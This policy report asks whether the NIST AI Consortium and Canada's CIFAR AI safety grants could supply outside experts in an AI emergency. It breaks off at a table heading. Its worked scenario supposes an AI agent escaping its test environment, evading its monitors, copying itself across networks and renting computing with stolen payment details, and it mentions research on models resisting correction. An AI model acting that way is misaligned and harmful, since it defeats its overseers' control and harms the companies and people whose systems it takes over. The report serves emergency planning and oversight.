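# AI safety consortia and research grant networks as emergency reserves of experts

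## What an AI emergency would ask of outside experts

AI safety institutes, some of which now call themselves security institutes, are government bodies whose technical staff test advanced AI systems and study how those systems could cause serious harm. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries. The institutes are small, but some have a much larger network of outsiders, made up of companies and universities that have joined a consortium and researchers who work on government grants. These people know a great deal about how AI systems fail, so a government might expect to be able to call on them when one fails badly.

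Whether outside experts would answer an emergency call depends first on what the government would want from them. An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm and the government must act within hours or days. An emergency call is a government's request for named outside experts to start work within that time.

### The institutes and their staff

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests leading models before and after release, briefs British and allied policymakers, and funds outside research. It reports having more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, and a budget of £66 million a year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a lower figure of roughly 100 employees in all. The counts don't quite agree, but by either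 one the British government has about a hundred people who can examine a frontier model in depth.

The American body, US CAISI, has far less money than its British counterpart. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and began as the US AI Safety Institute. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Garance Burke of the Associated Press described a "tiny" division with no permanent leader and $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British body's budget (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

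Burke gives no headcount, but a rough guess from the budget is a few dozen technical employees. If each costs $200,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 50 of them and leave nothing for computing. People on loan or on other NIST budgets would raise the number, while the departures Burke mentions would lower it. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors legislation to give the body a statutory basis, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

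The Canadian AI Safety Institute seems to have no public staff figure to compare with the British institute's, so anyone including it in an emergency plan would have to ask for the number.

Even a hundred people would be too few for a large incident. UK AISI divides its research among at least seven areas, from cyber misuse to AI's influence on people's opinions. If the staff were spread evenly, each area would have about 14 people. Perhaps three of the areas (cyber misuse, control and autonomy) are directly relevant to an AI system that has escaped human control, so about 40 people would have roughly the right background.

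A week has 168 hours, so staffing one position around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, or 2.8 people working 60-hour weeks. Ten such positions would take 28 to 42 people.

Ordinary work would continue during an emergency, and some of it would become more urgent. In April 2026 UK AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, which the company had withheld from the public. In an emergency, ministers would want equally fast checks on every model that resembled the one at fault. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff even in normal times.

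A further difficulty is that responding to emergencies is not clearly US CAISI's job. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official description of the body, lists its tasks as testing, voluntary agreements with developers, standards work and coordination with other agencies on evaluations. The US government's AI Action Plan does call for federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, with NIST and US CAISI in the lead. But the passage that *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes from the plan concerns standards and response frameworks and does not mention a staff of responders.

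It is also unclear who in Washington would call in the outside experts. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

When demand exceeds an agency's own capacity, it needs a surge pool, meaning people outside its staff whom it can bring in quickly. Military reservists are the familiar example. A latent surge pool is a group formed for another purpose, such as research, that might serve as a surge pool although its members have no agreed duty to do so. The consortium members and grant holders around the institutes are a latent surge pool at best. Each has a tie to the government, meaning a membership, grant or contract that formally links an outside expert to a government body.

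### An example call

Suppose an AI agent (a program in which a model takes actions by itself) begins copying itself from one company's network to others on a Friday evening. It rents cloud machines with stolen payment details. The first attempt to shut it down misses some copies. The government wants 20 outside specialists to start work within 72 hours and stay for two weeks.

This is a modest request, since twenty people working 60-hour weeks can keep only about seven seats filled around the clock. The scenario is also plausible. House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the Commons science committee to the British minister for AI, raised the case of several OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July. By October, the UK government was doing its own planning for AI incidents.

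*Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, November 2025) gives the fullest account of the people such a call would need. Its six authors work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI. In one of its seven crisis scenarios, which is close to the example call, an agent that US intelligence agencies built for cyber espionage breaks out of its test environment and spreads like a worm, seeking computing power in the United States, Europe, Russia and China.

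In the Institute for Law & AI report, the specialists would then look for running copies of the agent and disrupt them. They would work out behavioural signatures, patterns that reveal the agent even when it imitates legitimate traffic, so that the authorities could cut off its access to computing and money. They would pass what they learned to companies and help to harden vulnerable computing clusters. They would also find out how the agent got past its monitors, because otherwise the next agent would do the same.

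The same authors sort AI security talent into eight groups, which the table applies to the example call. The table's definitions follow the authors', but the jobs and the division of the 20 places are only one plausible arrangement.

| Group | What its people do | Job in the example call | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Stress-test models, find weaknesses, do immediate forensic analysis | Establish what the agent can do and predict its next moves | 5 |
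| Engineering and hardware implementation and monitoring | Watch computing use in real time, carry out rollbacks and shutdowns | Find the machines it runs on and switch copies off | 5 |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Develop methods to understand and control AI systems | Explain why it left its limits and whether related models would | 3 |
| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Analyse what happens when several models interact | Work out how the copies share information and react to losses | 3 |
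| Adversarial defence | Harden systems under attack, secure model weights, remove backdoors | Protect the clusters it is trying to enter | 2 |
| Application-layer security and abuse prevention | Defend against malicious prompts, secure the interfaces through which software reaches a model | Close the services it uses to act | 1 |
| Data integrity and forensics | Trace contaminated or sensitive data and verify its origin | Find out what data it took and passed on | 1 |
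| Systems safety and risk governance | Check security controls against federal and international standards | None at first; government staff can cover it | 0 |

O'Brien and colleagues assign only the first four groups to their escape scenario. They seem to have left out adversarial defence by mistake, since the tasks they describe include hardening computing clusters, so it has two places here. A different incident would change the column considerably. For a stolen model with strong biological design abilities, for example, they call for only evaluators and adversarial defence.

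A government calling on outside experts in an AI emergency would need, say, five people with one specialty and three with another, and having extra people in one specialty does little to fill a gap in another. A list of 300 AI researchers could still lack three who understand how copies of an agent coordinate.

### Where the specialists work

The central finding of O'Brien and colleagues is that most of the relevant experts work outside government, in industry, universities, federally funded research centres and nonprofit organisations, or as independent researchers. The Institute for Law & AI report names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as employers of hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, along with research centres such as MITRE and RAND and nonprofits such as Redwood Research. It also identifies pockets of talent inside government, at US CAISI, the Defense Advanced Research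 Projects Agency and the National Laboratories, but these teams are typically small and already overextended. The findings are informed judgments about the United States, based on interviews with practitioners rather than a census, though a census would probably not overturn them.

The authors argue that permanently hiring several hundred specialists at private-sector pay would be prohibitively expensive. Whether it would be depends on the salaries assumed. The $100 million a year that Obernolte has in mind would cover 200 people at $500,000 each, which a large government could afford. But The New York Times reported that some of UK AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages, and at $2 million each the same budget would cover only 50 people. UK AISI pays up to £145,000, excluding senior leaders, and relies on people who see the work as a "tour of duty". This has worked for about a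 hundred people, but it may not work for several hundred.

Their other argument is harder to answer. AI changes so fast that the people building the newest systems have the most current knowledge, and someone who leaves a company for a ministry starts to fall behind. UK AISI's researchers have access to unreleased models but do not receive information about how companies train the leading models.

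So some of the expertise will always have to come in from outside, and the normal ways of bringing it in are far too slow for the example call. Even the expedited federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI report. Three months is thirty times the 72 hours available. (The authors make six recommendations for closing the gap, the most ambitious of them a national reserve corps.)

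The companies with hundreds of suitable researchers are also the ones most likely to have built the escaped agent or a closely related one, so their researchers would probably already be working on the incident for their employer. A government that wants an independent view of what is happening needs specialists with no stake in the answer. Many of them work at universities and nonprofits, which is where research grants go. This is a good reason to take the latent surge pool seriously, though it doesn't show that anyone in it would respond in an emergency.

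### Six tests

A person on a membership roll or a list of grants counts towards the 20 only after passing six tests.

1. Named means that the government holds the person's own name. A duty officer who finds only a university's computer science department on the list has nobody to ring.
2. Skilled means able to do one of the jobs in the table. A professor who studies bias in lending models is an AI expert, but cannot trace copies of an agent through a cloud provider's logs.
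3. Reachable means that a message gets an answer in time. If the list holds an office email address and the researcher is hiking until Tuesday, the 72 hours run out first.
4. Eligible means free of any disqualifying conflict of interest and permitted to see the material. An engineer with stock options in the company that built the agent fails on the first count.
5. Released means that the employer agrees to let the person go. A cloud company whose own machines are under attack will want its best security engineer at home.
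6. Willing means that the person says yes. A postdoctoral researcher who passes the other five tests may still decline, because nobody can tell her who pays the legal bills if a shutdown she recommended takes a hospital offline.

A government can settle most of the first three in advance with a good list and some phone calls. Eligibility takes longer. In the United States, a Secret-level clearance typically takes several months, and access to the most sensitive material can take more than a year. The Institute for Law & AI report adds that many AI experts in the country are not US citizens and so cannot get the clearances some crises would require. NIST asks for citizenship even for ordinary research posts at US CAISI.

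Conflicts of interest would also be hard to resolve. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, sold an early stake in Anthropic after joining the institute and called the decision "expensive". He was taking on a role that has lasted years, but few people would sell their shares for two weeks' work.

Release by employers is the test most likely to fail for many people at once. O'Brien and colleagues expect organisations to resist lending staff in a crisis, because that is when those skills are most valuable to the organisations themselves. Employers who would happily spare someone in a quiet month may all refuse during the same emergency.

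Nobody designed the existing ties to meet these tests. The National (2026) reported that the NIST AI Consortium, the largest of the American networks, has six task groups on AI measurement science and evaluation and now focuses on innovation and adoption. UK AISI describes its grants, worth more than £15 million, as a way to speed up research on solutions. Looser arrangements were not designed for these tests either. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists federal hiring and guest researcher posts among the routes open to AI experts.

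Ties like these exist to produce papers, testing methods and standards, and any expert they yield who also passes the six tests is a by-product. In the normal course of awarding a grant, a panel learns the lead researcher's name and forms a view of that person's skill, at least at research. It has much less reason to find out whether the university would release the researcher on a Friday night, and a researcher signing up for two years of work on model evaluation has little reason to think about it either.

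## What members of the NIST AI Consortium have agreed to do

Members of the NIST AI Consortium have agreed to make reasonable efforts, at their own expense, to do joint research on how to measure AI systems. Their agreements don't commit them to respond in an emergency. The agreements name people at almost 200 organisations, which would be useful to an emergency planner, but adding a name takes paperwork that would be hard to finish in 72 hours.

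### From the 2023 notice to the 2026 restart

NIST announced the consortium on 2 November 2023 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), invited companies, universities and nonprofits to help NIST build a "measurement science" for trustworthy AI. NIST expected members to contribute expertise, models or data, and to help with infrastructure and workshop space. It had received more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). On 8 February 2024, NIST announced more than 200 members and described them as the largest collection of test and evaluation teams to date.

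It is hard to establish what the members did next. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, a news report from May 2026, noted that the agency had not released any records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Membership had meanwhile grown to more than 280 organisations.

On 29 May 2026, the AI Safety Institute Consortium became the NIST AI Consortium. NIST kept the work on measurement and added work on innovation and adoption, including promoting American AI systems. FedScoop traces the change to a recommendation in the government's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

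The expertise that NIST wants has also changed. The 2023 notice named 17 areas, while the joining page, updated on 20 October 2026, names 11. The page drops seven areas, including AI safety, red-teaming and fairness, and adds security vulnerabilities. It also uses "super intelligence" almost everywhere the notice used "AI". This looks like a change of vocabulary rather than subject, since NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's general page on AI under a new title.

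In July 2026, NIST said in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which implies that little had been happening. It is unclear whether they did. NIST updated the membership list in October, so someone is still managing the consortium, but there seems to be no public record of a meeting, draft standard or other result since August.

The task groups may well be meeting in private. The amended agreement limits members to one prescribed public statement about the consortium, and NIST asks to see op-eds before publication, so outsiders have very little evidence of how active the network is. They would learn more by asking a few members when they last heard from NIST.

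### The six task groups

The consortium's current work falls to six groups:

- The AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft group writes early drafts of standards for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements. Private-sector standards bodies then take the drafts further.
- The Annotation for AI Risks and Validity group helps to build tools for a NIST programme that assesses the risks and impacts of AI.
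- The AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods group identifies gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation.
- The Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations group, known as BENGAL, works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It studies leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and other weaknesses that limit the use of language models in intelligence analysis.
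- The AI Documentation Cards group writes standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- The Chemical and Biological Security group, which NIST is restarting from the old consortium, shares methods of evaluating AI that are relevant to those two fields.

None of these is an emergency response group, and it would be unfair to fault them for that. The consortium makes sense as a body for measurement and standards. Two testers can examine the same model and reach different conclusions because one gave it better tools or more attempts. A hospital or bank that wants to buy the model then can't tell what either score means. A common method would help only if the people who have to use it accept it, and they are more likely to accept one they helped write.

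So NIST has a good reason to put a seed company and several banks in the same consortium as OpenAI. It also lacks the people to do the work alone. When it first called for members, NIST (2023) said it would rely heavily on industry and others to carry out the tasks that a presidential order had just given it, which included creating test environments and developing benchmarks for auditing AI capabilities. A standards body can take months over a draft, which gives smaller members time to comment.

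Some of this work would be useful in an emergency even if no member sent anyone. If the developer of the escaped agent in the example call had filled in a good documentation card, responders could read on the first evening how the agent had been tested. Evaluators from different organisations could combine their results more easily if they already measured the same things in the same way. People who would later need to talk in a hurry might also meet through the chemical and biological group.

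The consortium could also take on work closer to emergencies without changing its scope. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the renaming notice, lists 13 focus areas, including cybersecurity, high-security AI data centres and the monitoring of systems after release. All three matter when an agent is copying itself between networks, but none has a task group yet.

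### Who the members are

The list of founding members that NIST published in February 2024 contains 224 organisations, not counting one duplicate entry. The table sorts them by type. Some classifications are debatable (Gladstone AI could be a technology company or a consultancy), but moving a dozen entries would not change the overall breakdown much.

| Type of organisation | Members | Share | Examples |
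|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 69 | 31% | OpenAI, NVIDIA, CrowdStrike, Workday |
| Nonprofits, think tanks, trade and professional associations, standards bodies | 65 | 29% | METR, RAND, National Retail Federation, IEEE |
| Universities and their institutes | 38 | 17% | Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, Wichita State |
| Consultancies, auditors, law firms, government contractors | 29 | 13% | Deloitte, DLA Piper, Booz Allen Hamilton |
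| Companies in other industries | 20 | 9% | Wells Fargo, Pfizer, BP, Deere |
| Government bodies | 3 | 1% | Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, Kansas, California |

About 40 of the 224 members, or roughly one in six, plausibly employ people who work hands-on with frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. About 18 train their own large models, including Anthropic, Google and the nonprofit EleutherAI. Not all of those models are at the frontier, but someone who has trained one large model could work with another. A further 11 or so test such models or study how they fail, including METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and RAND. The rest are perhaps ten universities with strong machine learning groups.

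The rest include the New York Public Library and Beck's Superior Hybrids, a seed company. Their staff would have little to offer in a search for copies of an agent, but some of these organizations would be very important in a different emergency. If an AI system were disrupting payments, the government would want to talk early to FS-ISAC, a member through which financial firms share information about threats.

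As of 20 October 2026, NIST's member list had 190 entries, including a few duplicates, about a third fewer than the 280 organisations it counted in May. NIST gives no reason for the drop. Existing members had to sign an amendment to their agreements, so some may have decided to leave, and others may still be waiting for their lawyers to review it.

Most of the organisations that work hands-on with large models have stayed. Excluding universities, the same rough count gives 25 now, compared with 29 in February 2024. Hugging Face, Databricks and the Allen Institute for AI are among those no longer listed. New members since then include SpaceXAI, MITRE, and two companies that test the security of AI systems, Gray Swan and Irregular. Among the universities, Stanford and Princeton are no longer listed, and Berkeley and Pennsylvania have joined.

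The only federal agency on the current list is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend government networks and critical infrastructure against attack. It has good reason to know whom to call at other members outside working hours, but joining the consortium does not give it the power to summon those people.

On paper, these organisations could fill most of the 20 places in the example call. METR and Apollo Research have evaluators. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle run the kind of cloud services from which the agent would be renting machines, and Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks defend customers' networks. The three places for specialists in how several AI agents interact are the hardest to match to a member. Finding suitable organisations is easier than establishing whether any of them would have to send someone, and on what terms.

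### The agreement, read for an emergency

Nearly every member signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside organisation do research together. Organisations that cannot legally sign one may join under a separate agreement if NIST allows it.

The clauses discussed here come from the template NIST drew up in 2023. NIST offers the current template to qualifying applicants and has sent the amendment to existing members, but its FAQs quote only the passage on public statements. Anyone planning to rely on the consortium should ask NIST for the amended text and check these clauses against it.

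Under clause 3.2, members do their research on a "reasonable efforts basis". In ordinary contract language, this means making a sensible attempt given their other commitments, without guaranteeing a result by a deadline. The clause also covers only research. A cloud company that sent none of its security engineers in response to the example call could argue strongly that it had broken no promise to NIST.

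Clause 3.3 rules out NIST funding for members. NIST could not choose otherwise, because federal law allows a laboratory to contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a CRADA but not funds. The example call would take 2,400 hours of work (20 people for two weeks at 60 hours a week), which would cost $480,000 at an illustrative rate of $200 an hour. Microsoft could easily afford to lend three people for two weeks. A small nonprofit that did the same would give up $72,000 worth of work, and might have to explain to its own funders why a project was late.

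Under clause 3.5 of the 2023 terms, members pay $1,000 a year to take part. PolicyRisk describes joining the renamed consortium as free, so NIST may have dropped the fee. The fee hardly matters for an emergency, since an organisation that could spare a specialist for two weeks could also afford $1,000.

Clause 4.6 is a bigger obstacle because it places testing of specific models outside the consortium when the testing raises national security concerns. Testing the escaped agent would almost certainly raise such concerns. The 2023 agreement therefore does not cover finding out what the agent can do, which is the job in the example call that most needs outside evaluators.

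The 2026 notice seems to keep this separation but allow an exception. According to PolicyRisk's summary, NIST and eligible members may do national security research in separate groups. NIST alone decides who takes part, and participants must meet additional security requirements. NIST planned to work out the requirements for classified work only after the launch.

In an emergency, a small group that the government had already chosen and vetted would be a much better starting point than the whole consortium. NIST does not describe any of the six task groups this way, although BENGAL comes close in subject. A planner should ask early whether such a group exists, since the ordinary membership list does not show this.

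Clause 6.2 lets a member leave on 30 days' notice. That is longer than the two weeks of the example call, so in theory no member could leave partway through, but a member that owes only reasonable efforts could stay and send nobody. The clause matters more between emergencies, when a planner who listed useful members in spring could find several gone by summer. The fall in membership during 2026 suggests this is a realistic worry.

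Finally, members agree in clause 7.2 to indemnify the government, which means covering certain losses it might suffer. A lawyer would need to determine how far this promise extends in an emergency. But the clause protects the government, not the outside expert who fears being sued over a shutdown. An employer's legal department would probably notice this before the expert did.

None of these clauses forbids a member from helping. A member company could offer to lend engineers, and it would have some advantages over a company outside the consortium because NIST has already screened it and the two have a contract they could adapt.

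In the renaming notice, NIST (2026) said it would probably review new applicants twice a year. An organisation outside the consortium could therefore wait months to join by the normal route, even if its expertise turned out to be vital in an emergency.

### The names in the agreements

The best argument for treating the consortium as a reserve of experts is that NIST requires each member to name in its CRADA every person who takes part. The rule covers people who help informally or temporarily, and even those who assist with the research without dealing with NIST or another member. NIST should therefore be able to identify which individuals at METR or Google have worked on consortium projects. Many professional networks keep records only of their member organisations.

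The same rule makes it hard to add anyone quickly. Suppose a member company's best person for tracing rented cloud machines is not on its project team. The company has to email the NIST office that handles agreements, NIST has to verify the change and issue an amendment, and a representative with authority to bind the company has to sign it. The expert can take part only after NIST has returned a fully executed copy.

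If everyone involved were available and acted quickly, this might take a day. But NIST mentions no fast track, and in July 2026 it was telling members that new team members would have to wait until it finished the current round of amendments.

The rule stops her only from working under the consortium agreement, so the government could still consult her in another way, such as under a separate contract. But she and the government would then have to settle pay, confidentiality and liability from scratch, which removes much of the benefit of having an agreement in place.

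NIST does not let people join as individuals, so an expert with no employer can get onto the list only if a member organisation takes them on.

Of the six tests, a list like this does best on the first, because it names the people. It may have some gaps, since the joining form lets an applicant type "UNKNOWN" if it has not yet chosen a team, but the organisation has to supply names before anyone can take part. The names are also spread across almost 200 agreements, and the government would need them in one searchable list to use them in an emergency on a Friday night.

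Skill is harder to judge from the agreements. On the joining form, an organisation states the main AI expertise it intends to bring, which is little evidence of any one person's skill. A company with hundreds of engineers might sensibly send its standards manager to a group that writes documentation templates, and NIST's list would then include the manager but not the engineers. Some of the about 25 organisations with hands-on experience may therefore have named nobody who does that work, so that count is a kind of upper limit.

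NIST's contact at each member is the principal investigator, who leads the organisation's side of the research. The joining form describes this person as the primary contact "for research activities", and the details may well not include a mobile number that somebody answers at night. When some members reported that their amendments had not arrived, NIST advised them to check "all relevant inboxes". A message in the wrong inbox does no harm when the deadline is weeks away, but in the example call it could use up most of the 72 hours.

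NIST's screening of applicants is a start on establishing eligibility, but the agency does not say that it checks whether the named individuals hold security clearances or own shares in AI companies. It also welcomes foreign organisations, and the current list includes the University of Genova and an institute at Queen Mary University of London. This makes sense for work on international standards, but their staff would have trouble getting clearances. Conflicts of interest would rule out others, since about 14 of the 25 hands-on organisations train large models themselves. The remaining 11 or so, plus the universities, are more independent.

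Consortium members have perhaps gone halfway towards agreeing to release their staff in an emergency. Someone with legal authority at each member organization signed the CRADA, and so accepted that the named staff would spend some time on joint research. But that doesn't commit the employer to releasing them for two 60-hour weeks, which wouldn't fit around a normal job the way meetings about evaluation methods do.

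The people on the list chose, or at least accepted, a role in developing measurement methods. Many might also be glad to help in an emergency, especially those at safety organisations who have spent years worrying about one, but the joining form has no question about whether they would.

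## Canada's AI safety research programme at CIFAR

NIST has a contract with each member of its consortium, whereas the Canadian government funds most of its outside AI safety researchers through a charity, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). CIFAR knows who its researchers are and what they work on. But there are few of them, and only three of the 14 projects that appear to be running in December 2026 are close to the example call. Neither the public record of CIFAR's federal funding nor its published conditions for grant holders mention emergencies.

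### Who could ask whom

The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million to spend over five years. It is an office within the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The department's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes the institute's two research streams. In one, researchers propose topics and CIFAR chooses among them. In the other, the government directs projects at the National Research Council, its own research organisation.

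CIFAR's stream gets C$27 million, more than half of the original budget. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada publishes a record of the agreement, which runs until 31 March 2029. The money is meant to buy five results:

- better scientific knowledge, skills and infrastructure
- collaboration between universities, companies and public bodies
- "AI Safety knowledge resources" for policymakers
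- the training and retention of highly qualified people
- the transfer of knowledge out of research

None of these is a duty to advise in an emergency. The knowledge resources come closest, but a report delivered next spring would meet that commitment. The record is only a summary, so a planner in Ottawa should check the full agreement. Unless the agreement requires more, CIFAR could refuse the department's request for help with the example call on Friday night without breaking any promise.

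CIFAR's hold over its researchers looks just as weak. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) is the call for proposals for its second round of small grants. It requires recipients to write one report after the first year and another within 45 days of finishing, give a short online presentation to the programme's research council, and speak at its annual meeting. A professor who met these requirements could ignore an emergency call and remain in good standing as a grant holder.

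The same call requires lead researchers to hold a faculty post at a Canadian university, and a head of department might object to losing a lecturer for two weeks in the middle of term. The grant covers the direct costs of the research project, so a postdoctoral researcher whose salary comes from it would probably need CIFAR's permission, or other funding, to spend two weeks tracking an escaped AI agent.

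The government could skip these steps and call a professor directly. Academics usually have some freedom to advise outside bodies, and many would take a call from a minister's office. But in that case, the grant would have done little more than help the government find the professor.

### What CIFAR has funded

By March 2026 CIFAR had announced 24 projects in four groups. The first ten were Catalyst Grants, each supporting up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Two Solution Networks followed, larger teams that each build and deploy a tool for one problem. These 12 projects account for the C$2.4 million that *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports as the programme's total for 2025.

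CIFAR then funded four Canadian projects under the Alignment Project, an international research fund led by UK AISI. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes these projects. A month later, CIFAR funded eight more Catalyst projects, mostly in the social sciences, which seem to be the latest awards.

| Group | Projects | Funding for each | Announced | Likely end |
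|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Catalyst Grants | 10 | C$100,000 for one year | June 2025 | Mid-2026 |
| Solution Networks | 2 | C$700,000 over two years | November 2025 | Late 2027 |
| Alignment Project | 4 | C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second | February 2026 | Early 2027 or early 2028 |
| Second Catalyst projects | 8 | Up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years | March 2026 | Early 2028 |

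The end dates are estimates from the announcements, and universities often let projects run late. If the first ten finished on time, 14 projects are running now.

The awards total about C$4.2 million, or C$4.8 million if all four alignment projects get a second year. That is less than a fifth of the C$27 million, and the agreement is almost half over. CIFAR has to pay for administration, and some of the money may support work at the three national AI institutes (Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto). Even so, enough may well be left to pay for a standby list, if the department and CIFAR agreed to use it that way.

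The programme supports perhaps 45 to 70 people at any one time. Davidson's review of 2025 counts more than 55 experts alongside the 12 projects, or between four and five per project. At that ratio, the 14 current projects would involve about 65 people. That may be too high, because the 55 could include advisers and because a C$70,000 grant pays for roughly one postdoctoral researcher. The announcements for the current projects name 33 people, and adding one junior researcher per project would bring the total to 47.

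### How many could help with the example call

Seven of the 24 projects study how language models and AI agents misbehave, or how to control them:

- Yoshua Bengio is developing a guardrail that monitors AI agents.
- Sheila McIlraith is turning written rules into formal limits on what agents may do.
- Gauthier Gidel automates the search for weaknesses in language models.
- Gillian Hadfield tests how groups of agents reason about norms.
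- Zhijing Jin uses game theory to keep control when several agents work together.
- Linglong Kong studies whether further training can correct a model that resists it.
- Bei Jiang estimates the rate of failures too rare for ordinary testing to reveal.

Another nine are technical or partly technical but focus on other topics, such as AI-assisted coding or private data that image generators memorise. Some of these researchers would be more useful in a different kind of emergency. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, for instance, designs safety systems for automated chemistry laboratories, and would be a good person to consult if the emergency involved an AI system running such a laboratory.

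The remaining eight have little to do with the example call. The two Solution Networks deal with fake evidence in court and with AI systems that work badly for speakers of some dialects. Davidson (2026) reports in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* that the second Catalyst round includes work on political persuasion, artificial empathy in healthcare and Indigenous governance of AI. These are sensible things for a public research programme to fund, since problems such as fake recordings in court already exist, while the escaped agent is hypothetical. But the people who work on them would be little help in finding copies of the agent.

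The grant dates make this worse. Bengio, McIlraith, Gidel and Hadfield all had first-round grants, which should have ended by mid-2026. That leaves Jin, Kong and Jiang, whose funding could run out in early 2027. At four or five people per project, their teams would total about 14, many of them probably students or postdoctoral researchers. The programme has therefore grown while moving away from the skills in the example call. This was partly deliberate, since the second Catalyst round required a lead researcher from the social sciences or humanities.

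Together, the seven teams' work matches only three of the groups in the example call (model evaluation, foundational research and multi-agent safety), which have 11 of the 20 places. The other nine places mostly involve finding rented machines, shutting down copies or defending a computing cluster, and none of the CIFAR projects is about these tasks. For that work, the government might do better with Cohere, a Canadian company that develops large models and has a memorandum of understanding with the institute.

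Project titles can also be a poor guide to the expertise of the people involved, so anyone drawing up a call list should read their CVs. For example, a second-round project on misinformation includes Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical AI safety research, and Matt Kowal of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

### The people who outlast the grants

A Canada CIFAR AI Chair leads each of the seven closest projects. The Chairs are researchers with long-term federal funding, and they include 11 of the 16 people who led first-round Catalyst Grants. When a one-year grant ends, the Chair normally stays at the university, while the postdoctoral researcher looks for another job, which may well be in California.

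A call list based on the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs would go out of date more slowly than one based on current grants. It would also grow, since the national AI strategy of June 2026 funds about 70 more research positions through the scheme (Swensrude, 2026, *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*). But the Chairs cover all of AI, including robotics and linguistics, and a list of professors leaves out many of the younger people who run the experiments.

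The department can already reach some of the Chairs more directly, because six of them sit on a ten-member advisory group that the minister appoints and Bengio leads. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* gives the group's terms of reference, which provide for a meeting every six to eight weeks "or as required" to respond to policy or operational needs. This provision is probably the closest thing to an emergency clause in the Canadian arrangements, and the department could use it to get ten experts onto a video call over a weekend.

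Some of them would be very useful on that call. David Duvenaud spent a year and a half at Anthropic leading a team that evaluated the alignment of its models, and David Lie specialises in computer security. But most members are volunteers who agreed to give advice, and the example call needs people to work 60-hour weeks. Members must also step aside when they have a conflict of interest, which could reduce the number available further. The department lists Jeff Clune as an adviser to DeepMind and Golnoosh Farnadi as a visiting researcher at Google, so both might have to leave the discussion if the agent ran on a Google model.

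Outside the CIFAR programme, the federal government is investing C$150 million in LawZero, a Montreal AI safety nonprofit that is building a new kind of AI model (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). That is more than five times the value of CIFAR's whole agreement. LawZero's staff could become a larger source of hands-on expertise than the grant holders, and a planner should find out whether the terms of the investment include any provision for helping the government.

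### The National Research Council stream

The institute can reach experts more directly through government-directed work because the people doing it are mostly public employees. If the department wants a National Research Council scientist to drop a project on deepfakes and examine an escaped agent, it has to persuade the scientist's managers, but it doesn't need to involve a charity or a university. The managers could still resist, since the department and the council work together under a memorandum of understanding, but both bodies answer to the same government.

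The work is also closer to what would be needed in an emergency. By late 2025 the stream had 13 projects, including some on the risks of autonomous agents and on methods for evaluating models. The council has since advertised for someone to set up an AI Safety Lab, funded by the institute and dedicated to testing advanced systems (National Research Council of Canada, *AI Safety Lab Lead (RCO)*). The council was still looking for a leader in 2026, so the lab may not have many staff yet.

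The institute could grow quickly. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, promises it another C$50 million to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models. If the institute spends much of that on permanent evaluators, Canada would have less need for a surge pool in the first few days of an emergency.

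Canada could also borrow experts from Britain. The two countries renewed their AI security partnership in October 2026 and said they would explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). That is well short of an arrangement that could put a British evaluator in Ottawa within days. An agent spreading between companies would also probably be in both countries, and UK AISI would be busy with its own response.

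### The six tests

The table compares the three Canadian routes. Several entries are judgments because the public documents contain little information about security clearances or contact outside working hours.

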